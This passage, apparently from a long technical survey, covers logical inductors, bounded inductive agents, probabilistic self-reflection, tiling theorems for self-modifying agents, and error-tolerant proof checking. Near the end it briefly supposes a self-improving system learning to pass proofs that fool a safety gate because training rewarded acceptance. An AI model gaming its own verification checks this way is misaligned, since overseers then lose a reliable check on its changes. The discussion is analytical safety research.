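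A recurring fault, however, can make the prices violate the criterion. For example, if a bug gives a known theorem a price of 0 every thousandth day, a trader can buy a share each time and make $1. The guarantee therefore covers temporary errors in the output of a program that otherwise works, but not permanent damage to the program.

The same theorem shows how little the criterion requires at any particular time. A sequence that gave every sentence a price of 0 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days and then switched to a logical inductor's prices would itself be a logical inductor. Early prices can be absurd even without such a change. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that on day 17 the price of "φ and ψ" might be 0.12 while the price of ψ was 0.01. The usual formula for conditional probability, which divides the first price by the second, would then give φ a probability of 1,200% given ψ.

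There is also no general way to calculate when the errors will be gone. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin ε, and name a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. Running two searches at once would then decide whether φ is provable. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin ε and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If φ has no proof, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search will eventually succeed. One of the searches must therefore finish, but no program can decide provability for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. So no such program exists for any logical inductor over such a theory.

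This rules out a computable bound that works for every theorem, but useful bounds may still exist for narrower classes of sentences or for particular algorithms. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the trade-off between speed and convergence as an open problem.

### When the deductive process is wrong

A logical inductor treats the output of its deductive process as settled. If this output is false but consistent, the prices still converge to agree with it. Suppose the process starts from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The price of that axiom must approach 1, because every plausible world makes it true, and a trader who bets against it can only lose. For any computable time limit, the reasoner will also learn to expect that no contradiction will turn up within it. It becomes certain that a contradiction exists while expecting never to see one, and the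 criterion does not require it to reconsider.

If the deductive process contradicts itself, the criterion stops requiring anything. Garrabrant and colleagues assume a consistent theory when they prove their theorems about prices, but this consequence follows from their definition of exploitation. Suppose a faulty prover outputs "91 is prime" on day 50 and "91 is not prime" on day 60. No world makes both sentences true, and the deductive process never withdraws a theorem, so there are no plausible worlds from day 60 onwards.

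A trader's net worth then counts only on the first 59 days. The trader can buy or sell only a finite number of shares in that time, so its possible gains have an upper limit. No trader can therefore exploit any prices, and every computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. A sequence that gives both "91 is prime" and "91 is not prime" a probability of 1 forever would pass. Even the prices from before day 60 are unconstrained, because the criterion applies to the sequence as a whole.

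The algorithm also fails, because to cap a trader's losses it has to find the worst result in any plausible world, and there are no such worlds left to check. A programmer could add a rule for this case, but the criterion provides no basis for choosing one.

This is a serious gap for a system that must allow for faults in its own prover. One wrong theorem can do more damage than any number of wrong prices on a single day, because the market has a way to correct prices but none to check theorems.

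### The cost of computing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, but they describe it as "abysmal". The search for prices shows why it is so slow. If the combined trader deals in only ten sentences and the algorithm tries only prices in whole cents, there are 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, possible lists of prices. For each list, the algorithm may have to check all 1,024 ways of making the ten sentences true or false. Each additional sentence multiplies the number of lists by 101 and doubles the number of checks per list.

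Users also cannot direct the algorithm's computation to the sentences relevant to one question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true or whether a proposed modification is safe. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that how the algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent.

*Logical Induction* (2016) does not intend its algorithm for practical use. The paper compares it to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run but shares its basic idea with practical methods that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. It suggests that a version with a small collection of very fast traders and approximate prices might work in a limited domain, but does not test one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives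 no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation it will need for a given task.

Logical induction is still useful as a definition. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, applies it to programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Within its time limit, a program that relies on proofs either proves that the other will cooperate or fails to. Levine suggests using logical induction to estimate the probability of cooperation in the meantime. The theorems would support this only over a long series of opponents, since they guarantee nothing about the probability assigned to one sentence on one day. The program would also still have to choose its own action after predicting the other's.

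### From predicting to choosing

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop a related theory for agents that make choices. Their theory uses only the rewards the agent actually receives and avoids counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent took an option that it does not take. They report that counterfactuals cause trouble when an agent uses a logical inductor's probabilities to pick the option with the highest expected utility.

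The agent faces a series of decisions. Each time it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises must grow without limit.

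Suppose that in round t the agent can either take a known amount x or bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Assume that the digits are unpredictable and that half of them are 1s. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. Taking the known amount always pays x, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Other hypotheses recommend the bet and promise slightly less than 0.5. The bet pays more than that on average, so the estimates must also approach at least 0.5. By the first condition, the agent must then earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average, so it must nearly always bet when x is below 0.5 and take the known amount when x is above 0.5.

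The theory also covers choices that depend on a prediction of the agent itself. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew in advance it would choose A would value B at 1, and so would choose B. If it knew it would choose B, it would value B at 0 and prefer A. A logically omniscient agent therefore cannot both know its choice and choose the best option. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A nearly all the time, because B gives no reward whenever the agent chooses it.

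Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so one that keeps overestimating the reward runs out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that the agent never rules it out permanently. In their example, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Over a million rounds, the first hypothesis receives about 14.4, enough for about 36 tests if it loses 0.4 in each.

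This takes far less time than computing a logical inductor by brute force. For instance, if the hypotheses take time proportional to t² in round t, the agent can run in time proportional to t² × log t. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent can't run within the same time limit as all the hypotheses it considers, unless it almost always has only one option or already expects the maximum reward.

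The guarantees again hold only in the long run, and they concern the reward in the current round, not effects on later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would also imply the kind of coherence a logical inductor has. Testing hypotheses also carries risk. An agent can safely lose a few bets on the digits of π to find out that a hypothesis is wrong. But if the hypothesis recommends rewriting the agent's code, a single test may destroy the agent's ability to learn from the result.

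## Trusting a future self by probability instead of proof

Löb's argument depends on a reasoner being completely certain about its own certainty. In November 2012 Paul Christiano, of the University of California, Berkeley, came to a MIRI workshop with the idea that a reasoner might escape such arguments if it knew its own probabilities only approximately. He developed the idea with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and their draft paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, appeared in 2013.

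That paper starts from Tarski's theorem that an expressive language cannot define its own truth. Logicians usually respond by discussing truth only in a richer language, or by leaving some sentences neither true nor false. But the second response sets no limit on how many sentences end up undefined, and these include many ordinary statements about the system itself. Christiano and his co-authors give sentences probabilities instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

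### A probability function that describes itself

Let P be a function that assigns coherent probabilities to the sentences of a language, and let the language include a symbol for P, so that its sentences can mention their own probabilities. Ideally, P(φ) would lie between a and b exactly when P assigned probability 1 to the statement that it did. But this rule leads to a contradiction for a sentence λ that means "P(λ) < 1". Under the rule, P(λ) is below 1 exactly when the sentence "P(λ) < 1" has probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to λ, so P(λ) would be below 1 exactly when it was equal to 1.

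The *reflection principle* keeps only one direction of the rule. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A milder liar sentence, G, means "P(G) < 0.3". If P(G) were 0.2, P would assign probability 1 to P(G) being below 0.3, and so to G, not 0.2. If P(G) were 0.4, P would assign G probability 0, not 0.4. The only value left is exactly 0.3. The principle then makes P assign probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.299 and 0.301, or within any smaller margin of 0.3, but not to its being exactly 0.3. P assigns a 30% probability to P(G) being slightly under 0.3 and 70% to its being 0.3 or slightly over, which gives G the required probability of 0.3.

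This violates Gaifman's condition, because for each n, P assigns probability 1 to P(G) being within 1/n of 0.3, but it does not assign probability 1 to this holding for all n at once. P also has to assign probability 1 to the first sentence, λ, which says that P(λ) is below 1. λ is therefore false, although P's error about its own value is smaller than any positive number.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that P cannot be certain of the reflection principle either. P is already certain that P(λ) < 1. If it were also certain of the principle, it could infer that P(λ) = 1, a contradiction. An agent with these probabilities can therefore satisfy the principle without being able to rely on the fact that it does.

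The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that send each point to a set of points. The proof maps each coherent assignment Q to the set of assignments that are certain of the true interval statements about Q. The theorem implies that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, so it is certain of the true interval statements about itself. The proof gives no method for finding this assignment, and no program could compute it because it is coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved a computable counterpart for logical inductors. In the long run, if an inductor's price for a sentence is between a and b and not too close to either, the inductor is nearly certain that the price is between a and b.

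### Where Löb's proof stops working

One of Löb's three facts about provability was □A → □□A. Its probabilistic version would be that whenever P(A) = 1, the statement "P(A) = 1" also has probability 1. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that adding this rule to even a minimal theory of probability produces a contradiction. If P(λ) = 1, then by the rule the statement "P(λ) = 1" also has probability 1. That statement is the negation of λ, and a sentence and its negation can't both have probability 1, so P(λ) is not 1. But that is what λ means, so the theory has proved λ and must give it probability 1, which is a contradiction.

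The reflection principle lets P know its own probabilities to any precision short of exact. If P(A) is 0.9, P can be certain that P(A) is above 0.899, or above 0.8999, but not that it is at least 0.9. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails with any such margin, however small. He also gave a counterexample to a probabilistic version of the theorem, which works for any statement the reasoner can refute. For example, P gives "91 is prime" probability 0, so it is certain that this probability is below 0.9. It is therefore certain that "if P gives '91 is prime' at least 0.9, then 91 is prime", because the first half is false. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then force P to accept that 91 is prime. A proof-based agent cannot make the same argument, because it cannot prove that its own system contains no proof of "91 is prime".

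This removes an obstacle, but it gives an agent no reason to trust its successor. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent would tile.

### Reflective oracles, and the button again

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano found a related fixed point by allowing random answers. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program print 1 with probability above p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program could ask whether it will print 1 with probability above 0.5, then print 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Always giving the same answer would make the oracle wrong. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so the oracle is allowed to answer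 at random.

With such an oracle, agents can have accurate beliefs about themselves and each other. But the oracle is much too powerful to build, and it sidesteps the problem of Vingean reflection, because a parent agent could look up what its successor would do.

The procrastination paradox also returns, here and in Christiano's logic. Let Bₙ be the probability that someone presses the button at step n or later. If agent n waits, Bₙ only has to equal Bₙ₊₁. Setting every Bₙ to 1 satisfies this, so each agent can be sure the button will be pressed even though nobody ever presses it.

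One suggested repair is to make later events matter less. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of pressing the button by 10%. If nobody presses it, the value at each step must be 0.9 times the value at the next, so any positive value would have to grow by about 11% a step. But the values can't exceed 1, so they must all be 0, and an agent that sees this will press the button. The drawback is that the agent cares less about the future.

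### Handing one decision to a later self

An agent that maximises expected utility can accept some risk of error in its successor. Take the 25 numbers between 2 and 100 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, of which 88% are prime. An agent has one of them in front of it and must decide whether to print it. Printing a prime earns 1 point, printing a composite costs 10, and leaving the number out earns nothing. Printing it now is worth

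0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 10 = −0.32,

so the agent would leave it out. But it can also leave the decision to its later self, which will have had time to divide by 7. For numbers this small, that settles the matter. The later self sometimes slips, however, and acts on the wrong answer with probability ε. Handing over is then worth

0.88 × (1 − ε) − 0.12 × ε × 10 = 0.88 − 2.08ε.

If ε is 5%, this is about 0.78, and the agent should hand over. It should do so for any error rate up to about 42%. A proof-based agent that requires a guarantee against composites could not hand over at all.

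If a composite loses the agent 1,000 points, the value of handing over the decision falls to 0.88 − 120.88ε. That value is −5.16 at an error rate of 5%, and the agent should keep the decision unless ε is below about 0.73%.

Unlike the proof-based constructions, this calculation includes execution errors, but only as accurately as the agent can estimate them. If the agent believes that ε is 0.5% when it is really 2%, then in the high-stakes case it expects to gain 0.28 points but will lose 1.54 on average. So the agent needs to know roughly what its later self's choice will be worth, though not whether that self will print the number.

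### When an agent has no wish to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues look for general conditions under which an expected-utility agent would leave its later self alone. Their results are mathematical sketches. The agent has starting probabilities, a utility function, and a *policy*, which assigns an action to every observation it might make. Its memory counts as part of the observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the policy to give a particular action after some other observation. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but modifies nothing. For a robot that rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to use the iron. The agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self.

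Ordinary expected-utility agents can fail this test. In a problem called *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. Before the toss, though, that same agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

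*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this because the agent judges every action by its starting probabilities, whatever it has since observed. The agent pays without having to rewrite itself. One of UDT's two versions, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy in one calculation. For this version, Demski and colleagues need only *Policy Fairness*, the assumption that a policy's value depends on its outward behaviour. Any self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modifying, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has worked out all its future choices in advance, which Vingean reflection is supposed to make unnecessary.

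UDT 1.0 chooses separately for each observation. After observation o it takes the action a with the highest value of

E(u | my action after o is a),

where u is utility and the expectation E uses the starting probabilities. The agent can remain uncertain about its other choices, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it may settle for red both times.

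The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 rules this out by assuming *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if some other policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's own action when the agent considers it separately. Demski and colleagues are unhappy with this because the agent's self-trust then depends on an unjustified assumption that it thinks its decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces both assumptions with five others.

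| Assumption | What it means | What the agent must know about its later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A modification fixes one response to one other observation and cannot force further modifications. | Nothing |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A modification is worth the same as its twin combined with a policy that already contains the forced response. | Nothing |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Leaving the later action to "whichever is best in combination" is worth at least as much as the best specific pair of actions. | Its value, or an overestimate, but not the choice itself |
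| Action Coordination | The later action that looks best alone is also the one that belongs to the best pair. | That the two calculations agree, with certainty |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0. | The rule, but not its result |

Suppose the agent is considering a modification m that would make its later self print every number. The proof compares m with leaving the later self alone:

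1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth the same as pretending to make the change when the later self is going to print every number anyway.
2. This is one specific pair of actions, an ordinary one now and another later, so it is worth no more than the best such pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than taking the best ordinary action now and leaving the later self to pick the other half of the best pair, whatever that turns out to be.
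4. By Action Coordination, the later self will pick the same action if it simply chooses what looks best to it at the time.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that its later self chooses this way, so this condition changes nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

So m is worth no more than the best ordinary action, and the agent does not strictly prefer it. The agent could still modify itself when the two are equally good.

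The theorem depends mostly on the third step. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. It also excludes reasonable self-doubt. Suppose an agent thinks that a particular later action would be worth 0.7, but that whatever it ends up choosing will be worth only 0.6, because it expects to make mistakes. It would do better to commit to that action now. The theorem assumes that the agent has no such doubts, so it does not show that an agent like this one should trust itself.

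Fixing a single response is also a much smaller change than replacing a whole program. Demski and colleagues expect future theorems to allow larger changes, but not unlimited ones, because an agent that learns from experience can never finish observing the effects of a permanent change.

The agent also needs a source for its probabilities. The proof has the agent form expectations about its own expectations, which Christiano's P would allow, but nobody can compute P. A logical inductor is computable, but its early prices can be almost anything, and an updateless agent would keep relying on them. In a later essay, *coherent care*, Demski calls the need to supply a prior "a real cost" of UDT and asks which mathematical truths the prior should include. Sam Eisenstat has proposed adjusting a logical inductor so that each day's change in prices counts as a Bayesian update. The agent could then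 treat what it learns by thinking as a kind of observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some further consistency conditions will lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

### Allowing for an error in the estimate

A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove the need to know exactly what the later choice is worth. It appeared on a personal website with no author or date, though it cites a manuscript from September 2025. The author is probably Eduard Kapelko. The site belongs to Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who mentions no connection with MIRI and lists a "cyclic ablation" paper among other projects, and Kapelko wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025), an experiment on removing deception from a small language model.

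The note lets the agent undervalue its later choice by up to ε. Only the third step of the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax, and the later steps do not magnify the error, so the conclusion becomes

value of m ≤ value of the best ordinary action + ε.

The agent that expected 0.6 from its own judgement and 0.7 from a fixed action has an ε of 0.1. It may prefer to modify itself, but by no more than 0.1. The note treats the last two steps the same way. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the chance that each assumption fails adds a further error to ε. Errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 would allow a preference of at most 0.04.

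This bound can partly account for a fault in the machine. Suppose the later self has a 1% chance of breaking its own rule, whatever the agent does now. The note's formula includes that chance twice, so the fault adds about 0.02 to the bound. But learning would not remove the fault, and a modification that repaired it might be what the agent ought to want.

To make the errors shrink, the note has the agent face the same decision repeatedly and uses the auction-based agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer to learn what each pair of actions is worth. It concludes that the average error over all rounds so far approaches 0. The agent could still make large errors in individual rounds, and for a system that can rewrite itself, one such error could be enough to make it unsafe. For example, if the agent made the largest possible error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 1,000 such errors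 in the first million rounds, and the average would still approach 0.

Learning the values isn't enough, because the agent's present action may be correlated with its later one. In the note's example, the first of two actions is worth 0.9 if the later self chooses well and 0.2 if it chooses badly, while the second is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better either way. But if the agent expects to choose badly later whenever it takes the first action, and well whenever it takes the second, it will compare 0.2 with 0.8 and take the second. The main theorem therefore assumes that the present and later choices are independent.

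The note offers two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can settle for the best arrangement among those in which the problem does not arise, which may not be the best overall. Or it can commit itself to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but ever more rarely, so that the losses from exploring don't affect the long-run average. The earlier argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* fails if the agent explores, because it then sometimes takes an action other than the one it judges best.

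The agent never has to carry out an irreversible modification to explore, because it can test the harmless twin together with the later action that the modification would have forced. But it still has to take that action. If the modification would have made its later self delete the backups, the agent must at some point delete them to find out what that is worth. An agent that faces a decision only once cannot explore at all.

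According to the note, this route no longer requires omniscience, but it still depends on consistency conditions that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would be enough. Each modification can still change only one response, and the agent must use the same logical inductor before and after the change. The note leaves open what happens when a successor computes its own probabilities, as a more capable replacement would.

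## Allowing for mistakes already made in one's own reasoning

A reasoner that forgets to carry the 2 when multiplying 7 by 13 gets 71, and can end up sure that 91 is prime. Thinking for longer won't help if every later step relies on that mistake. To correct it, the reasoner has to allow for the possibility that an earlier step was wrong. Logical inductors recover from temporary errors in their own prices and can learn from proofs that arrive late, but they treat whatever their prover supplies as certain.

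### How sure anyone can be of arithmetic

In the essay *Infinite Certainty* (2008), Yudkowsky argues against giving probability 1 to anything, even 2 + 2 = 4, because under Bayes' theorem no evidence could then change the reasoner's mind. He also suggests testing a claim of 99.99% confidence by asking whether the person could make 10,000 equally confident statements and be wrong about once. He doubts that people could do this with statements like "53 is prime".

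That looks too pessimistic, because the proof is so short. If 53 were composite, it would have a prime factor below 8, so a person only has to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7. But 10,000 such proofs take 40,000 divisions, and 99.99% confidence allows only about one mistake among them. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess, based on how often hospital staff get drug doses wrong. At that rate there would be about 40 mistakes. A person who did every division twice could do much better, since two independent slips would hit the same division only about once in a million. Careful checking can therefore justify 99.99% confidence, though no finite amount of it justifies complete certainty.

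A reasoner that allows for its own mistakes gives "53 is prime" a probability slightly below 1, even after proving it. This conflicts with coherence, which requires probability 1 for every theorem.

### Hume's regress

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (1739), the philosopher David Hume argued that the rules of mathematics are infallible but people apply them fallibly, so they should judge each result by how often their reasoning has gone wrong before. That judgement is also fallible, so it needs a further judgement, and so on for ever. Hume thought that each new doubt must weaken the original belief until nothing remained of it. He didn't expect anyone to stop believing things, because human nature prevents it.

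The doubts don't have to add up like this. Suppose an answer has a 95% chance of being right if the reasoner's assessment of itself is sound, and a 50% chance if it isn't. Suppose the soundness of that assessment depends in the same way on a further assessment, and so on. One level of doubt leaves the answer at 95%. Two levels leave it at

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9275,

and three at about 91.7%. However many levels follow, the figure never falls below 10/11, or about 91%. Multiplying by 0.95 at every level would take it towards 0, but that leaves out the cases in which the answer is right although the assessment is not.

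Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, doubts that anyone has to add the further levels. In his example, a person will lose $1,000 if they have solved a quadratic equation wrongly, and their record shows that they get 95% of such equations right. They should pay up to $50 for insurance. If they also have a record showing that their past estimates of their accuracy were always 3 percentage points too high, they should lower the 95% to 92% and pay up to $80, though their answer to the equation stays the same. For the next level they would need a record of how well they correct their estimates, which hardly anybody has. Millican concludes that reason does not oblige people to continue without such evidence.

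A machine could follow the same rule by keeping statistics on its errors and stopping when it has no more statistics to use. It would still be uncertain of its answer, so it would need to determine how much the remaining doubt matters.

### When the argument itself may be flawed

Ord and colleagues answer this for arguments about catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated the probability of X only on the assumption that A is sound. The full probability is

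P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A flawed) × P(A flawed).

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is still about one in a billion, but the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

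A proof that a self-modification is safe makes the first term 0. Suppose the proof has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and a change without a valid proof has a 10% chance of doing harm. Then the risk is

0 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001.

If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful change over 100 independent changes is about 9.5%. The system can lower this risk by checking its proofs better. It can also prefer changes that would probably be harmless even if the proof were wrong, which a purely proof-based agent has no reason to do.

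Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

They divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may misrepresent the case in question, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. For a safety proof, these correspond roughly to the axioms, the formal description of the machine, and the steps of the proof. If their chances of being right are 99.9%, 98% and 99.9%, the whole argument is sound with probability

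0.999 × 0.98 × 0.999 ≈ 0.978.

Most of the 2.2% chance of a flaw comes from the description of the machine, so rechecking the steps would hardly reduce it.

A flaw could also mean that the catastrophe is *less* likely than the report says. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. The same problem arises with probabilities close to one. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Somebody with no other information should be much less sure than that, because the model may be wrong.

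Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, because that would take a further argument about the first one. They recommend finding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

### Repeating the work

Allowing for earlier mistakes matters most in long arguments. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the probability that a 200-step argument is free of error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

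John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) treats such errors as a normal part of computing. In one example, a circuit stores a single bit and may flip it by mistake in each cycle. If the chance of a flip is 1%, the bit is correct after 200 cycles with probability ½ + ½ × 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 50.9%, hardly better than a coin toss.

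Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³.

If three checkers each err independently 10% of the time, exactly two are wrong in 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

The component that counts the votes can fail too. If it errs 1% of the time, the total error rate rises to about 3.7%, and extra copies can never bring it below 1%. Von Neumann proved that voting throughout a circuit can keep errors under control if every component errs less than about 0.73% of the time. But his construction roughly triples the number of components with each step, so a chain of 200 steps would need about 10⁹⁵ of them. He called this impractical and developed another method, *multiplexing*, which carries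 each signal on a large bundle of wires. The bundle counts as "on" or "off" when nearly all its wires are in that state. No single component decides the result, and if the components are reliable enough, a larger bundle can make the chance of error as small as the designer likes.

Adding more checkers to the vote also helps. With five independent checkers, the majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends von Neumann's analysis of the highest tolerable error rate to such votes.

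All these figures assume that the errors are independent. Von Neumann admitted that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let them depend on one another, but chose the simpler assumption. Suppose that three checkers all fail together in 5% of cases, perhaps because they use the same faulty library, and otherwise err independently 10% of the time. The majority is then wrong with probability

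0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 0.077.

Using five checkers would lower this only to about 5.8%, and no number of checkers would get it below 5%.

A *gate*, the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification, could require all three checkers to approve. If their errors were independent, the gate would accept only 0.1% of bad changes, though it would also reject about 27% of good ones. With the shared failures, it would accept about 5.1% of bad changes. Such a system would benefit more from a checker that fails in different ways than from another copy of the same one.

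### Trusted checkers

Voting works for any kind of answer, but proofs allow a better method because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. A *trusted checker* is a small program that verifies each step of a proof, so that nobody has to trust the prover. The prover in the 200-step example still makes a mistake 87% of the time, but the checker rejects those attempts and the prover tries again. A faulty proof gets through only if the checker accepts a bad step.

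Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is built around a checker of this kind, called the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes the kernel as Lean's smallest and most trusted part, one that handles only a very simple language. The tools that help people write proofs can be large and unreliable. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel should reject any invalid proof they produce.

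But the kernel can have bugs too. The worst kind is a *soundness bug*, which lets it accept a proof of a contradiction and therefore of any statement. Several were found in the summer of 2026. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found in July with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later Ramana Kumar, probably the same Kumar who worked with Fallenstein on HOL4, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about a simple procedure on whole numbers. It relied on another kernel bug. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

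One protection is to run the same proof through kernels written by different people. Slides from Lean (2026) list several and note that a disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that neither would catch alone. But this protection can fail. The independent kernel nanoda did not have the bug Kumar had found, but it had a different one, and he showed that a single proof could exploit both. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, attributes the failure to blind spots that the two programs share, whereas the release note from Lean (2026) says the bugs were unrelated.

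If the release note is right, independence gives less protection than von Neumann's formula implies. Random faults in two unrelated programs rarely coincide, but a person or program can search for a proof that fools both. A self-improving system might do this without intending to deceive, if its training rewarded the prover whenever the gate accepted a change.

Another protection is to prove the checker correct. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for the proofs that the Linux operating system can use to decide whether small programs are safe to run in its core. While building it, the developers found 13 bugs in BCF, an existing checker. BCF left 7.2% of the proof steps in its own test files unchecked, and it also accepted forged proofs that Keel rejects. The proof that a checker is correct needs checking too, which brings back Hume's regress, but an attacker now has to find a mistake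 in that proof as well as in the checker.

A correct checker can also run on faulty hardware. Ord and colleagues mention the arithmetic fault in Intel's Pentium chip, which affected 3 to 5 million processors in 1993. Repeating a calculation on another chip of the same design could repeat the error, so the second run should use a different design.

The checker also takes its axioms for granted, though for some purposes they don't have to be true. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies to Lean the same distinction that underlies the consistency waterfall. Consistent axioms are enough to trust a proof that a program never does some forbidden thing, but not a proof that something will eventually happen.

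Finally, the formal statement may not match what its author meant. Suppose a programmer carelessly defines a prime as any number above 1 that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide. The checker will accept a proof that 91 is prime, even though 91 is 7 × 13, and the proof will be valid under that definition. A safety proof has a further gap, because it concerns a mathematical model of how the program runs, and the real machine may behave differently.

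The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, shows how far people can close these gaps. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) cites reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof. One of them, nanoda, checked 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations and found no errors. Two tools also compared the theorem with a separate statement of the hypothesis that relies only on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. People still have to trust Mathlib's definitions, but mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says. There is no comparably settled statement of what makes a self-modification safe.

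### Conclusions that a reasoner can take back

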